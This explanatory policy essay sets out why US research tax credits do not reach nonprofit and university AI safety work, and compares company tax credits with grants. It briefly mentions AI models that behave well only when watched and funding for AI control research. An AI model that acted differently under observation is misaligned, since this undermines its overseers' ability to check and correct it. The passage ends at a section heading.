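# Why research tax credits miss nonprofit and academic AI safety work, and what could reach it

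## How a research tax credit works and why tax-exempt bodies cannot claim it

A research tax credit lowers the income tax of an organization that pays for research. Governments offer such credits because a company that pays for research rarely captures all of the benefit. Rivals copy the results, and staff take what they learned to other jobs. Gary Guenther, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes this reasoning and the American credit in *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). He writes that numerous studies put the average return to society at two to four times the return to the company that paid.

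Some advocates want an additional tax credit for AI safety research, which is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to find, measure and reduce the harm they could do. AI companies do part of this work, but universities and nonprofit institutes also do much of it, and they generally owe no income tax.

If the law gave a tax credit worth 25% of spending on AI safety research, a profitable AI company that spent $1 million on a safety project could subtract $250,000 from its income tax bill. A nonprofit research institute that spent the same amount on the same project would owe no income tax, so the credit would save it nothing.

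The 25% rate comes from a March 2025 proposal by an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). The group planned to press Republicans to include it in that year's reconciliation bill, a large tax and budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the package in July 2025 without adding a safety credit to the existing research credit, and that part of the law still had none in April 2026. A February 2026 bill, listed in BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), would create a different AI tax credit, for companies that train their workers to use AI. It went to committee.

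### Credits, deductions and refunds

A tax credit reduces the tax an organization owes, whereas a deduction reduces its taxable income. US corporations pay federal income tax at 21%, so a $250,000 deduction saves a company $52,500, while a $250,000 credit saves it the full $250,000.

The company in the example also gets a deduction. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) explains that under section 174A of the tax code, which Congress added in 2025, a business can deduct its domestic research costs in the year it pays them. Deducting the $1 million project saves the company $210,000. The nonprofit gets no such saving, but only the credit puts it at a disadvantage. The deduction just means that the company pays no tax on the income it spends on research, and the nonprofit pays no tax on the donations it spends on research either.

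Suppose the company had a poor year and owes only $100,000 in tax, less than the value of its credit. A nonrefundable credit can only reduce that tax to zero, so the remaining $150,000 of the credit goes unpaid. If the credit is refundable, the Treasury sends the company that $150,000 in cash. A refundable credit could in principle reach the nonprofit too, since the government would pay the full amount to an organization that owes no tax.

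The existing US research credit is nonrefundable. A company that cannot use all of it can apply the excess to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years. The law also limits how much tax a company can cancel with business credits in a single year. In simplified terms, the company must still pay a quarter of whatever it owes above $25,000. A company with a $100,000 tax bill could therefore use $81,250 of credit this year and carry the rest to other years. A Treasury analysis that Guenther cites found that companies use only about half of their credits in the year they claim them.

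Neither a loss-making company nor a nonprofit owes tax today, but the company can carry its unused credit forward and use it if it turns a profit within the next 20 years. An exempt organization expects to owe no tax on its main activities in any of those years.

Tax exemption comes mostly from section 501 of the tax code. The best-known exempt organizations are 501(c)(3)s, which include charities, most private universities and many research institutes. State universities are public bodies and get much the same treatment on a different legal basis. In both cases, the exemption covers the organization's main purposes, but unrelated commercial income is still taxable.

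### How a company works out its credit today

The flat 25% credit in the example is simpler than anything in current US law. Congress created the research credit in 1981, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. The rules are in the Internal Revenue Code's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, and a safety credit could well borrow some of their definitions.

A company first identifies which of its research qualifies for the credit. The work must be technological, use experimentation, and aim to develop or improve the company's own products or processes. It must also take place in the United States or its territories.

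The company then adds up its qualified research expenses. These are the wages of researchers and of those who directly supervise or support them, the supplies they use up, certain payments for computer time, and a share, usually 65%, of what the company pays outside researchers. Wages made up 70% of the total in 2014. Buildings, equipment, overhead and fringe benefits such as health insurance do not count. These costs may make up a quarter to a half of business research spending, according to a 1995 estimate that Guenther cites.

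Next comes the base amount. The credit applies only to spending above a base, which is meant as a rough stand-in for what the company would have spent anyway. Companies have a choice of two formulas. The regular credit is 20% of the excess over a base tied to the company's sales, and for older firms the calculation reaches back to their records from 1984 to 1988. The alternative simplified credit, which Congress added in 2006, needs only the research spending of the current year and the previous three:

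credit = 14% × (this year's qualified expenses − half the average of the previous three years)

A company that had no qualified expenses in at least one of those three years gets 6% of this year's expenses instead.

Guenther applies both formulas to a hypothetical established firm. It spent $53 million, $60 million and $60 million on qualified research in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and $55 million in 2022. The average for the first three years is about $58 million, and half of that, $29 million, is the base under the simplified formula. The 2022 spending exceeds this base by $26 million, and the firm gets a credit of 14% of the excess, or $3.6 million. Under the regular formula it would get $2.5 million. In 2014, corporations claimed $7.8 billion under the simplified formula, 73% more than under the regular one.

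This firm cut its research by $5 million in 2022 and still received $3.6 million. The credit is officially for *increasing* research activities, but the base is only half of past spending, so a company that keeps its research spending flat still collects 7% of its qualified expenses every year.

### What an extra $1 million earns

The amount a company gains by doing more research is a more useful measure of the incentive. If the AI company already claims the simplified credit and adds a safety project with $1 million of qualified expenses, its credit this year rises by 14% of that amount, or $140,000.

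The project's spending then raises the three-year average by $333,333 in each of the next three years. The base is half the average, so it rises by $166,667. At 14%, that costs the company $23,333 of credit a year, or $70,000 over three years. Guenther says the base rises by 33% of the extra spending, but that is the rise in the average, and the base rises by half as much. The company keeps $70,000 of its $140,000, or slightly more after allowing for the delay before it loses the other half. At an interest rate of 5%, those later losses are worth about $63,500 today.

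A permanent increase leads to the same result. If the company spends the additional $1 million every year, its extra credit falls from $140,000 in the first year to about $117,000 in the second, about $93,000 in the third and $70,000 each year after that.

The Internal Revenue Code's *§280C Certain Expenses for Which Credits Are Allowable* further reduces the benefit, on the principle that a company should not deduct a cost that the government has in effect repaid. If a credit covers $140,000 of the project, the company's own cost is $860,000. The company can reduce its research deduction by the amount of the credit, which costs it $29,400 at a 21% tax rate. Or it can keep the whole deduction and accept a credit that is 21% smaller, $110,600 instead of $140,000. The federal result is the same for a company that can use both the deduction and the credit in full. More than 90% of corporations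 took the smaller credit in 2014.

This cut was milder for tax years 2022 to 2024, when a company had to make an adjustment only to the extent that its credit exceeded its deduction for the research. The July 2025 tax law brought back the stricter rule, and most companies must now choose between the two options again, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025).

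| Effect of one extra $1 million of qualified expenses | Simplified credit | After the section 280C reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the project | +$140,000 | +$110,600 |
| Each of the next three years | −$23,333 | −$18,433 |
| Total over four years | $70,000 | $55,300 |

So the 14% credit is worth about 5.5% of the extra qualified spending. These figures hold if the company owes enough tax to use its credits at once, its research stays above the base in the following years, and all of the $1 million qualifies. If a quarter to a half of the $1 million goes on overhead, benefits and equipment, which do not qualify, the company gains roughly $28,000 to $41,000.

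A flat 25% credit would be far more generous than this, but the nonprofit would gain nothing under either.

### No tax bill to reduce

As in the opening example, the most obvious barrier to a direct claim by an exempt organization is that the research credit is nonrefundable, so an organization with no tax bill cannot use it.

Congress could remove this barrier, as it has for other credits. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-T* (2025), which cover the tax return that exempt organizations file for business income, list twelve credits that charities, state governments and other untaxed bodies can take in cash. The research credit is not among them, and all twelve concern energy, clean fuels and vehicles, or carbon capture.

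Making the credit refundable would not be enough, though. Refundability determines how the government pays an organization that has earned the credit, but most research by tax-exempt organizations would not earn it, for reasons unrelated to how much tax they owe.

### Research as part of a business

Section 41 counts an expense only if the taxpayer pays it "in carrying on any trade or business". The Treasury regulation, the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*, gives this phrase the same meaning as in section 162, the general rule on business deductions. Broadly, that means a regular activity carried on for profit. The research must also relate to a particular business that the taxpayer is running when it pays for the work. According to the Treasury's 1989 explanation of the regulation, available from Tax Notes, a taxpayer that is not carrying on the business to which the research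 relates cannot claim the credit.

An exception for start-ups lets a new company with no business yet count its in-house research if it does the research mainly to use the results in a business it will run later. This helps a firm that plans to sell an AI product next year, but does little for an institute that plans to publish its results.

Under a related test, the research must be intended to produce information that will help develop a new or improved "business component" of the taxpayer. The statute defines this as a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the taxpayer will sell, lease, license or use in its own business. The improvement can be in function, performance, reliability or quality.

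Whether safety research qualifies can depend on who employs the researchers. If a team at an AI company develops a way to detect false answers and builds it into the model the company sells, the work has a good chance of qualifying, because the model is a business component and the team has made it more reliable. A university group might develop the same method, test it on several companies' models and put the code online for anyone to use. The method may improve all of those models, but the group has no business component of its own because none of them is the university's product.

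Universities license some of their inventions. Because the definition of a component includes things that a taxpayer holds for license, a university with a patent to license might argue that it has one. It would still have to show that it was carrying on a business when it paid for the research. It would also need to owe tax that the credit could reduce, and the tax code generally exempts royalties earned by tax-exempt bodies.

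Both tests make sense for a credit that Congress designed to encourage commercial research, but they are a poor fit for research whose main product is public knowledge. A new safety credit could drop them and define eligible work by its subject. If it used section 41's definition of qualified research, it would include both tests, even if it paid out in cash.

### Research that someone else has paid for

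Another exclusion affects nonprofit and academic researchers, who depend largely on grants. Research does not qualify to the extent that another person or a government funds it "by any grant, contract, or otherwise". The Treasury's detailed rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *§ 1.41-4A Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*. Despite its outdated title, the rule interprets the exclusion now in section 41.

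If the organization doing the research keeps no substantial rights to the results, the rule treats the work as fully funded, and none of the expenses count toward the credit. If it keeps substantial rights, it subtracts the funding from the expenses that would otherwise qualify. The experience a research team gains from the work is not a substantial right.

An example in the rule shows the arithmetic. Company B agrees to do research for A for a fee of $120, which A must pay whatever the outcome. B spends $150: $100 on in-house research, $40 on outside researchers and $10 on overhead. Only 65% of the $40, or $26, counts as a research expense, so B has $126 of expenses that might qualify. If B has no rights to the results, it can claim nothing. If it can use the results in its own business, it subtracts the $120 and is left with $6 of qualified expenses. With good enough records, B may instead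 spread the fee over all of its costs, leaving $25.20.

If a foundation's grant pays for the nonprofit's whole $1 million project, the exclusion removes all of the expenses, whatever rights the nonprofit keeps. If the grant pays for $800,000 and the nonprofit finds the other $200,000 itself, at most a modest part of the work avoids the exclusion, and that part must still meet the business tests. Research that a university pays for out of its own endowment income would probably avoid the exclusion entirely. The treatment of unrestricted gifts is less clear, because the rule's examples all concern agreements for a specific piece of research.

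The exclusion for funded research applies to defense contractors and universities alike, and is not aimed at nonprofits. It stops whoever performs the research from claiming a credit on money that someone else put at risk. Payments that depend on the research succeeding do not count as funding, because the performer then carries the risk. A company that pays for outside research may be able to claim a credit on the payment, which is a separate way the credit could support outside researchers.

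### The payroll-tax version

New companies often have no income tax to pay either, so in 2015 Congress let small, young firms set their research credit against the payroll tax that employers pay on wages. A firm qualifies if its gross receipts for the year are below $5 million and it had no receipts before the five-year period that ends with that year. Firms could at first offset up to $250,000 a year, and Congress raised the limit to $500,000 for tax years that begin after 2022. A firm can use the option for no more than five tax years.

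An exempt research institute might look like a natural candidate. It owes no income tax, but nonprofit employers generally owe the employer's share of Social Security tax, as companies do. The rate is 6.2% of wages up to an annual limit, which was $147,000 per worker in 2022. An institute that pays 20 researchers $140,000 each owes $173,600 a year.

A start-up with the same 20 people on the same pay, in its first year of research, could count all $2.8 million of wages towards the credit. At the 6% rate for companies without a research history, it would receive $168,000 before any section 280C reduction. That would cover nearly all of a year's Social Security tax on its staff, whereas the institute pays the tax on its own staff in full.

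The payroll option excludes tax-exempt bodies because section 41(h)(3)(B) provides that a qualified small business "shall not include an organization which is exempt from taxation under section 501". Congress chose this exclusion, and the way the credit is calculated does not require it. The payroll option lets start-ups use the credit when they have no income tax to offset, and exempt employers also owe payroll tax that a credit could reduce.

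If Congress deleted the sentence and did nothing else, fairly little would change. The payroll option is only another way to use a credit that an employer has already earned under the ordinary rules, so the institute would still have to show a business, a business component and research that it paid for itself. An institute that has had income for more than five years would not qualify, and neither would a university with receipts of $5 million or more. The exclusion does show, however, that "they owe no tax" is an incomplete explanation of why exempt bodies get nothing, because they do owe payroll tax, which Congress already lets other employers reduce for doing research.

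### What an exempt body with business income could claim

A tax-exempt charity or university still owes income tax on the profit from any business it regularly runs that is unrelated to its exempt purpose. If it is organized as a corporation, it pays the same 21% rate as a company. *Taxation of Business Income of Certain Exempt Organizations* (2023), part of the United States Code, applies this tax to state universities too. The organization can take a standard deduction of $1,000 and deduct research costs that belong to the taxable business.

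An exempt body that owes tax on unrelated business income can also use business credits against that tax. Tax990's *When should I attach Form 3800 with Form 990-T?*, a help page from a seller of tax-filing software, describes how the organization attaches the general form for business credits to its return. So it is slightly too strong to say that exempt bodies cannot claim the research credit.

Suppose the safety nonprofit also sells transcription software to law firms. After all other deductions, the software business has a profit of $501,000. The nonprofit subtracts the standard $1,000 and owes 21% of the remaining $500,000, or $105,000, before the credit. For several years it has spent $600,000 a year of the business's own revenue on qualified research to improve the software. The simplified credit is 14% of the amount above $300,000, or $42,000, and the section 280C reduction brings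 it to $33,180. This is below the annual ceiling of $85,000 in this case, so the nonprofit can use the whole credit and pays $71,820 in tax.

The credit is for research that improves the transcription software. The nonprofit's spending on AI safety does not count toward it, because that research is not part of the software business. The nonprofit has no further research credit to set against the remaining $71,820 of tax.

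An exempt body's safety research is itself unlikely to count as a taxable business under the tax code. A university or hospital pays no tax on income from research it performs for any client. The same is true of an organization that exists mainly to do fundamental research and makes its results freely available to the public. Any other exempt body pays no tax on income from research for the federal government or a state. In each case, the organization must also leave out the related costs when it calculates its taxable income. These rules save universities and institutes significant money, but they also leave no tax on research income for a credit to reduce.

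The three exemptions for research income leave a narrow gap. They would not cover an independent nonprofit that tests an AI company's unreleased model for a fee and keeps the results confidential, because it is not a university, its client is not a government and the public does not get the results. Even then, the fee is taxable only if the testing is unrelated to the nonprofit's exempt purpose, which is hard to argue for an organization that exists to make AI safer. If the fee were taxable, the AI company would still have funded the research, so the nonprofit could claim a credit only if it kept substantial rights in the results and spent more on the work than the company paid.

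## The case for a credit aimed at AI companies

Supporters of a company credit want to influence how AI companies train, test and release the most capable models. Iskandar Haykel makes the case in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the March 2025 proposal. Haykel wants leading developers to do more safety research because they have the money, the technical expertise and the best access to the newest systems.

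These companies spend much more on making their models capable than on making them safe. Haykel explains this with the usual argument for research credits, that much of the benefit of research goes to others. A company may also fear that safety work will delay its products while its rivals release theirs. Three political economists modeled a race between AI firms and found that competition may lead firms to put speed ahead of safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

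Haykel's main example is OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new team that would study severe risks from AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and the team's leaders resigned. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to stay ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion.

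### The 2025 proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a credit of 25% of a company's spending on AI security research and responsible development. Haykel describes it as a credit for developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than the year before and publish its findings, although it could redact sensitive details.

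The developer would also need a public safety framework, a document explaining how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have one, so they would need to do little to meet this condition. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give Congress a reason to review whether it had worked.

Eight areas of research would qualify: AI security, alignment with human values, safety (defined as robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI.

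Haykel gives the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as the part of Matrix's income that becomes tax-exempt. But at the 21% tax rate, exempting $10 million would save Matrix only $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent on the research. A true credit would save it the full $10 million, cutting its tax bill from $210 million to $200 million. Haykel and the group's memo both call the incentive a 25% tax credit, so they probably intend the larger saving.

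The example also leaves out the rule about the previous year's spending. Suppose Matrix spent $36 million on safety research last year. The proposal could mean that Matrix gets a credit on all $40 million once it passes the $36 million mark, or that it gets a credit only on the extra $4 million. The difference is large:

| What Matrix would save | As a true credit | As tax-exempt income |
|---|---|---|
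| 25% of all $40 million | $10 million | $2.1 million |
| 25% of the $4 million increase | $1 million | $210,000 |

If Matrix had spent $40 million or more last year, it would get nothing in any of these cases.

Haykel applies the rate to all $40 million, but also says the rule should reward new research instead of subsidizing existing work. A credit on all research spending would do this poorly, because the government would pay Matrix $10 million in a year when its research spending grew by $4 million, and many AI companies' safety budgets might have grown that much anyway.

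A credit on the increase alone would cost less, but raising spending one year can reduce a company's credit the next. If Matrix adds $1 million of research this year, it earns an extra $250,000. Its baseline then rises by $1 million, so if its safety budget is growing quickly, it loses $250,000 of credit next year. At an interest rate of 5%, Matrix gains only about $12,000 from getting the money a year early. The existing research credit has a milder form of this problem because its base rises by only a sixth of the extra spending in each of the next three years. Congress could avoid the problem with a baseline that does not depend on the company's own recent spending.

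### How a credit could matter to a rich company

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that the low level of safety research is a matter of how AI companies allocate their money. In his view, companies with billions of dollars can pay for safety teams without help but choose to spend the money on other things. A credit would address this by changing the calculation when a research director decides where to send the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

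Arbel developed the idea with Mirit Eyal-Cohen, a tax scholar at the same university. In their 2026 law review article, *Racing to Safety*, they estimate that companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on developing more powerful systems as on safety. They argue that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

Current tax law does little to favor safety research over capability research. Research is the most favored type of investment in the federal tax code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), and a company can claim the existing credit for capability work as well as for safety work that improves its products. A safety credit would make safety work cheaper relative to capability work. Suppose the research director must choose between a safety project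 and a capability project that each cost $1 million. The credit adds $250,000 to the return on the safety project, which is enough to change the decision if the capability project would earn the company $200,000 more, but not if it would earn $5 million more.

The allocation argument therefore depends on how many of these decisions are close. Arbel writes that companies' incentives to invest in capabilities are already "saturated". If this means they have funded nearly every capability project worth funding, the next one should earn little more than it costs, and a modest credit could persuade a company to fund safety research instead.

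A 25% discount might not have persuaded OpenAI to give its safety team more computing power. By Arbel's account, the company promised the team 20% of its computing power but gave it 1% to 2%. One of the team's leaders complained on resigning that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI presumably had other uses for the chips that it valued more.

A safety credit might not cover the computing. The existing research credit covers only some rented computing and no purchased equipment. OpenAI wants the Treasury to update the rules for capacity that companies reserve in other firms' data centers, and a Bloomberg Tax column, *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, supports the request. A safety credit that borrowed the current rules would lower the cost of researchers' wages more than the cost of computing, which OpenAI's safety team lacked.

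Giving AI companies more money also carries some risk, because a company can spend its tax savings on anything. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) models subsidies to competing developers. It finds that subsidizing a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidizing one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. A credit tied to safety spending is less risky than a general subsidy because it makes safety cheaper, but it becomes more like a general subsidy if the company would have done the research anyway.

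### An incentive that Congress might accept

Supporters also think a credit would be easier to pass than a safety mandate. Arbel points to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats AI as a race with China and calls for fewer regulatory barriers. A tax credit would not slow companies down or impose costs on them, and a senator could support it without voting to restrict American firms.

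Arbel presents the credit as a step toward regulation rather than a permanent substitute for it. Researchers still do not know what a good safety standard for AI would require, and subsidized research could help them find out. Once leading companies adopted better practices, courts could treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, and Congress could later write them into law. Arbel notes that the nuclear industry created its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators codified the same norms. Arbel also expects a credit to strengthen the position of people inside AI companies who already argue for more safety work.

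The credit would not need a new agency either. Under the 2025 proposal, the Treasury and the IRS would run it and could consult other bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on what should qualify.

Axios reported in March 2025 that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation and would probably find an incentive more acceptable, but this political argument for a credit has not yet produced a law. By the summer of 2026, some members of Congress wanted to tax AI instead. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax certain uses of AI and spend the revenue on jobs programs rather than safety.

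### The orphan drug precedent

Arbel models the safety credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The cost of developing a drug doesn't depend much on how many people need it, so drug companies had little reason to work on rare diseases even when they had plenty of money. The Act gave them a tax credit for testing these drugs in people. According to Arbel, that credit redirected the next dollar that wealthy companies spent, and a safety credit could do the same.

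*Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, in the U.S. Code, sets the credit at 25% of qualifying expenses, the same rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. Congress halved the rate from 50% in 2017. A company does not have to exceed a spending baseline to claim the credit, but it cannot also claim the ordinary research credit on the same expense, according to the text of the law on LegalFix. Americans for Responsible Innovation says its credit would complement existing research incentives but does not say whether a company could claim both for the same work.

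Drug development for rare diseases increased greatly after the Act. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that US regulators approved 10 drugs for such diseases in the decade before 1983 and 274 between 2006 and 2015. Half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their kind. It also cites a 2008 study by Wesley Yin that associates the Act with more drug development for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

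It is hard to say how much of this the credit caused, because the Act also gives a company seven years of exclusive rights to sell an approved orphan drug, and regulators offer a faster route to approval. The Act also created grants for clinical testing, which can go to universities as well as companies. Much of the growth came late. Regulators granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year until 2003, twenty years after the Act, but granted 476 in 2017. Bagley and colleagues connect the rise to advances in genetics, which let companies develop drugs for smaller groups of patients.

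They also doubt that the incentives still lead to drugs that companies would not otherwise develop. Prices have risen so much that a drug for a small group of patients can be very profitable. Orphan drugs accounted for 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs from 1995 to 2005 and 20.6% from 2006 to 2016. The Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion of orphan drug credits in 2017, and some of that money probably went to drugs they would have developed anyway.

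One Percent Steps' policy brief *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) recommends ending the exclusive sales period and relying on tax credits, which a company would repay if its drug earned so much that it evidently had not needed help. Japan similarly taxes companies on orphan drugs that earn more than 100 million yen a year until they have repaid their subsidies, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Eyal-Cohen, who also publishes as Mirit Eyal, lists a paper in progress titled "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall" in a 2026 CV.

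The comparison with AI safety is weakest once the research succeeds. A drug company then has a product that only it can sell, often at a high price. An AI company that claimed the proposed safety credit would have to publish its results, and competitors could use them for free. Arbel acknowledges that a tax incentive would not fully solve this problem, and therefore also suggests other rewards, such as priority in government contracts and patents that the owner must license to everyone at a modest price. The orphan drug record is thus reasonable evidence that a generous package of incentives can redirect corporate research, but weak evidence that a 25% credit alone could.

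The package also left more than 95% of registered rare diseases without an approved orphan drug, according to *Proposed 'Grant-And-Access' Program With Price Caps Could Stimulate Development Of Drugs* (Valverde, Reed and Schulman, 2012). Drug companies choose which drugs to test and have good reason to choose the more profitable ones. With a safety credit, AI companies would choose which safety problems to study and would have the same reason to favor work that improves their products.

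### Capability research relabeled as safety

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to tell from ordinary development, because much of the work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions can make it less harmful, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Arbel mentions studies in which scores on safety tests rose along with general capability, so a company can appear to have made progress on safety without working on it. The eight areas in the 2025 proposal would not help much to distinguish safety research from ordinary development. For example, research on how people and AI can work together effectively could include much normal product design.

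Arbel replies that companies already have ample reason to invest in capabilities, so it would make little sense for them to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially if getting caught would damage their reputation.

This is a fair answer to the worry that companies would divert the money, but relabeling can be much simpler. A company can do the research it had already planned and describe more of it as safety on its tax return. If Matrix relabeled $20 million of product research, it would gain another $5 million of credit. Its safety spending would also appear to have grown, which would help it pass the previous year's baseline.

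Tax authorities already deal with doubtful claims for the existing research credit. *Research Credits on the Farm*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, warns farmers to be wary of anyone who tells them they can claim a large credit for research they did not know they were doing. It quotes a tax court judge who asked, "Which came first, the research or the research credit study?" *Research Credit Audits*, by Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, reports that the IRS has examined claims more closely in recent years and revised the form that companies use.

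The orphan drug credit has a safeguard that an AI safety credit would lack. Before a company can claim the credit, the Food and Drug Administration must agree that the drug is intended for a particular rare disease. The 1983 Act defined a rare disease as one for which a company could not expect to recover its costs from US sales. A year later, Congress added a limit of 200,000 patients, which is easier to check but is a weaker sign of whether a company needs help.

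Even with a specialist agency and a numerical limit, companies found ways to qualify more of their work. Between 2009 and 2015, 16% of orphan approvals were for subgroups of a disease that companies had defined by a biological marker. Companies also seek orphan status for new uses of drugs they already sell for common conditions. Bagley and colleagues accept that some of these uses are valuable discoveries, but others may have needed no subsidy.

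No US agency certifies AI safety research in this way, and no simple number separates it from other research. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include measurement problems among the pitfalls of AI tax policy. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), an earlier draft of the *Racing to Safety* proposal. According to the review, Eyal and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor could verify, such as alignment research and tests against attacks, and refine them as the field matured. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would only favor capability research.

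According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, companies would have to document their safety work in detail, and the IRS could draw on its experience with research claims. Arbel says that the 2026 article includes a system of attestation and audits. These measures would make false claims riskier, but Eyal and Arbel acknowledge that the IRS may lack the expertise to judge them. The agency would probably need technical help, which reduces the advantage of using an existing tax authority. Audits would also do little about honest claims for valuable safety research that the company would have done anyway for commercial reasons.

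### Companies with no taxable profit

AI companies can have large revenues and still owe little income tax, because they spend heavily and can deduct their research costs immediately. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a tax scholar at George Washington University, told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that AI firms are "pretty much not paying anything in tax."

A company in this position would have to carry a nonrefundable credit forward. Drug companies can do this for 20 years with the orphan drug credit, according to *How Adopting the Orphan Drug Credit Benefits Qualifying Life Science Companies*, by the accounting firm Withum. But the delay weakens the incentive. A $250,000 credit used in ten years is worth about $153,000 today at an interest rate of 5%, or about $62,000 if the company's investors expect a 15% return. It is worth nothing if the company never makes a profit.

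Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that are losing money. A developer could sell a transferable credit to a profitable company for somewhat less than its face value. Any of these options would let a company benefit from the credit even if it owed no tax. They would also remove the simplest reason for leaving out nonprofits, which is that they have no tax bill.

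### The omission of outside researchers

The 2025 memo, Haykel's article and Arbel's essay do not mention safety research at universities or nonprofits, so they give no reason for excluding it. Haykel's point about money, expertise and access explains why companies should do more of this research, but it does not show that others should get no support. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says that much of the critical expertise in AI security and assurance is in universities and start-ups as well as in leading AI companies.

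A supporter could still defend the narrower design on the grounds that some safety research requires access to a company's unreleased models, and only the company can decide to test a model for longer before release. If the aim is to change how companies spend their own money, paying a university does not achieve it. Outside researchers would also benefit from the requirement that companies publish their findings. These are good reasons for a company credit, but outside research would still need funding from another policy.

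Eyal-Cohen and Arbel come closest to providing one. Besides the credit for safety research and another for customers who buy secure AI products, they would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety initiatives. The 2025 draft also included tax surcharges on companies that failed to meet safety standards. In Narotzki's account of that draft, revenue from penalties would pay for independent safety research and better safety tests.

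This could bring money to universities and nonprofits, but unreliably. If Matrix had claimed $10 million of credits and then released a system that caused a serious failure, the government could recover up to $10 million. Outside researchers would receive nothing until such a failure occurred, and they might then wait years while responsibility was disputed. A research institute could not easily hire permanent staff on that basis.

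The orphan drug credit supports outside work more directly by letting a company count 100% of what it pays outside parties for clinical testing, compared with the usual 65% under the research credit. Neither Arbel's essay nor the 2025 proposal includes a similar rule for companies that hire outside safety researchers.

The 2025 proposal defines eligible research by subject, which avoids the business tests in the existing law. But Haykel describes the credit as one for developers of frontier models, so a nonprofit institute that studies other organizations' models would be ineligible even if the credit were refundable.

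## The case for funding universities and nonprofits by grant

Governments and foundations usually support safety research outside AI companies with grants, which pay a chosen researcher or organization to do specified work. A grant can go to an organization that owes no tax, and the funder commits the money before the research begins. The funder can also choose questions with no commercial value. Because the money need not come from an AI company, researchers can study a company's models without working for it.

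### Funding that does not depend on tax

Suppose a foundation awards $1 million to the nonprofit institute in the opening example. The institute can receive the grant even if it owes no tax, and it does not have to run a business or improve a product, as it would to earn the research credit. The grant can also pay for the whole of a $1 million project. A 25% credit would leave the institute to raise $750,000 elsewhere, even if the government paid it in cash.

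But funders set their own conditions, which can exclude some of the same organizations. AI Forge is a new US program for university research on AI security. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. An independent safety nonprofit could at best join a university's team as a subcontractor.

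The timing of the money matters most to organizations without savings. With a cash credit, an institute would pay its researchers for a year, file a tax return and then wait for the refund. A signed grant agreement lets it hire people knowing it can pay them.

Grants don't always provide cash in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a Challenge Fund for outside researchers. It pays them monthly in arrears, with advance payments only in exceptional cases, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. A nonprofit with a one-year, £200,000 project would need to cover roughly £17,000 of costs at a time, which is still much easier than covering the full amount.

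### Questions with no commercial return

A mathematician might try to prove that a certain training method can never produce an AI model that behaves well only when people are watching. A proof would help every developer, and a failed attempt might show why no such guarantee is possible. But neither would give a company anything to sell, and even with a 25% credit, the company would still pay most of the cost.

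A grant funder can support research simply because it considers the question important. UK AISI's main grant program, the Alignment Project, funds work on two broad problems described in its *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science can apply.

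The American program, AI Forge, has a similar rationale. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university research outside medicine. It covers interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. In a June report, DARPA (2026) said the program would complement commercial research instead of duplicating it. The agency hopes that early, publicly funded work will make these problems less risky for AI companies to invest in later. Universities are expected to release what they produce under permissive open-source licenses, so anyone could use it.

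AI companies still had some influence over the agenda. DARPA defined the program's research challenges in a workshop with eight leading AI companies. Their advice probably makes the research more useful in practice, but it could steer public money toward problems the companies already care about.

### Evaluation and replication by outsiders

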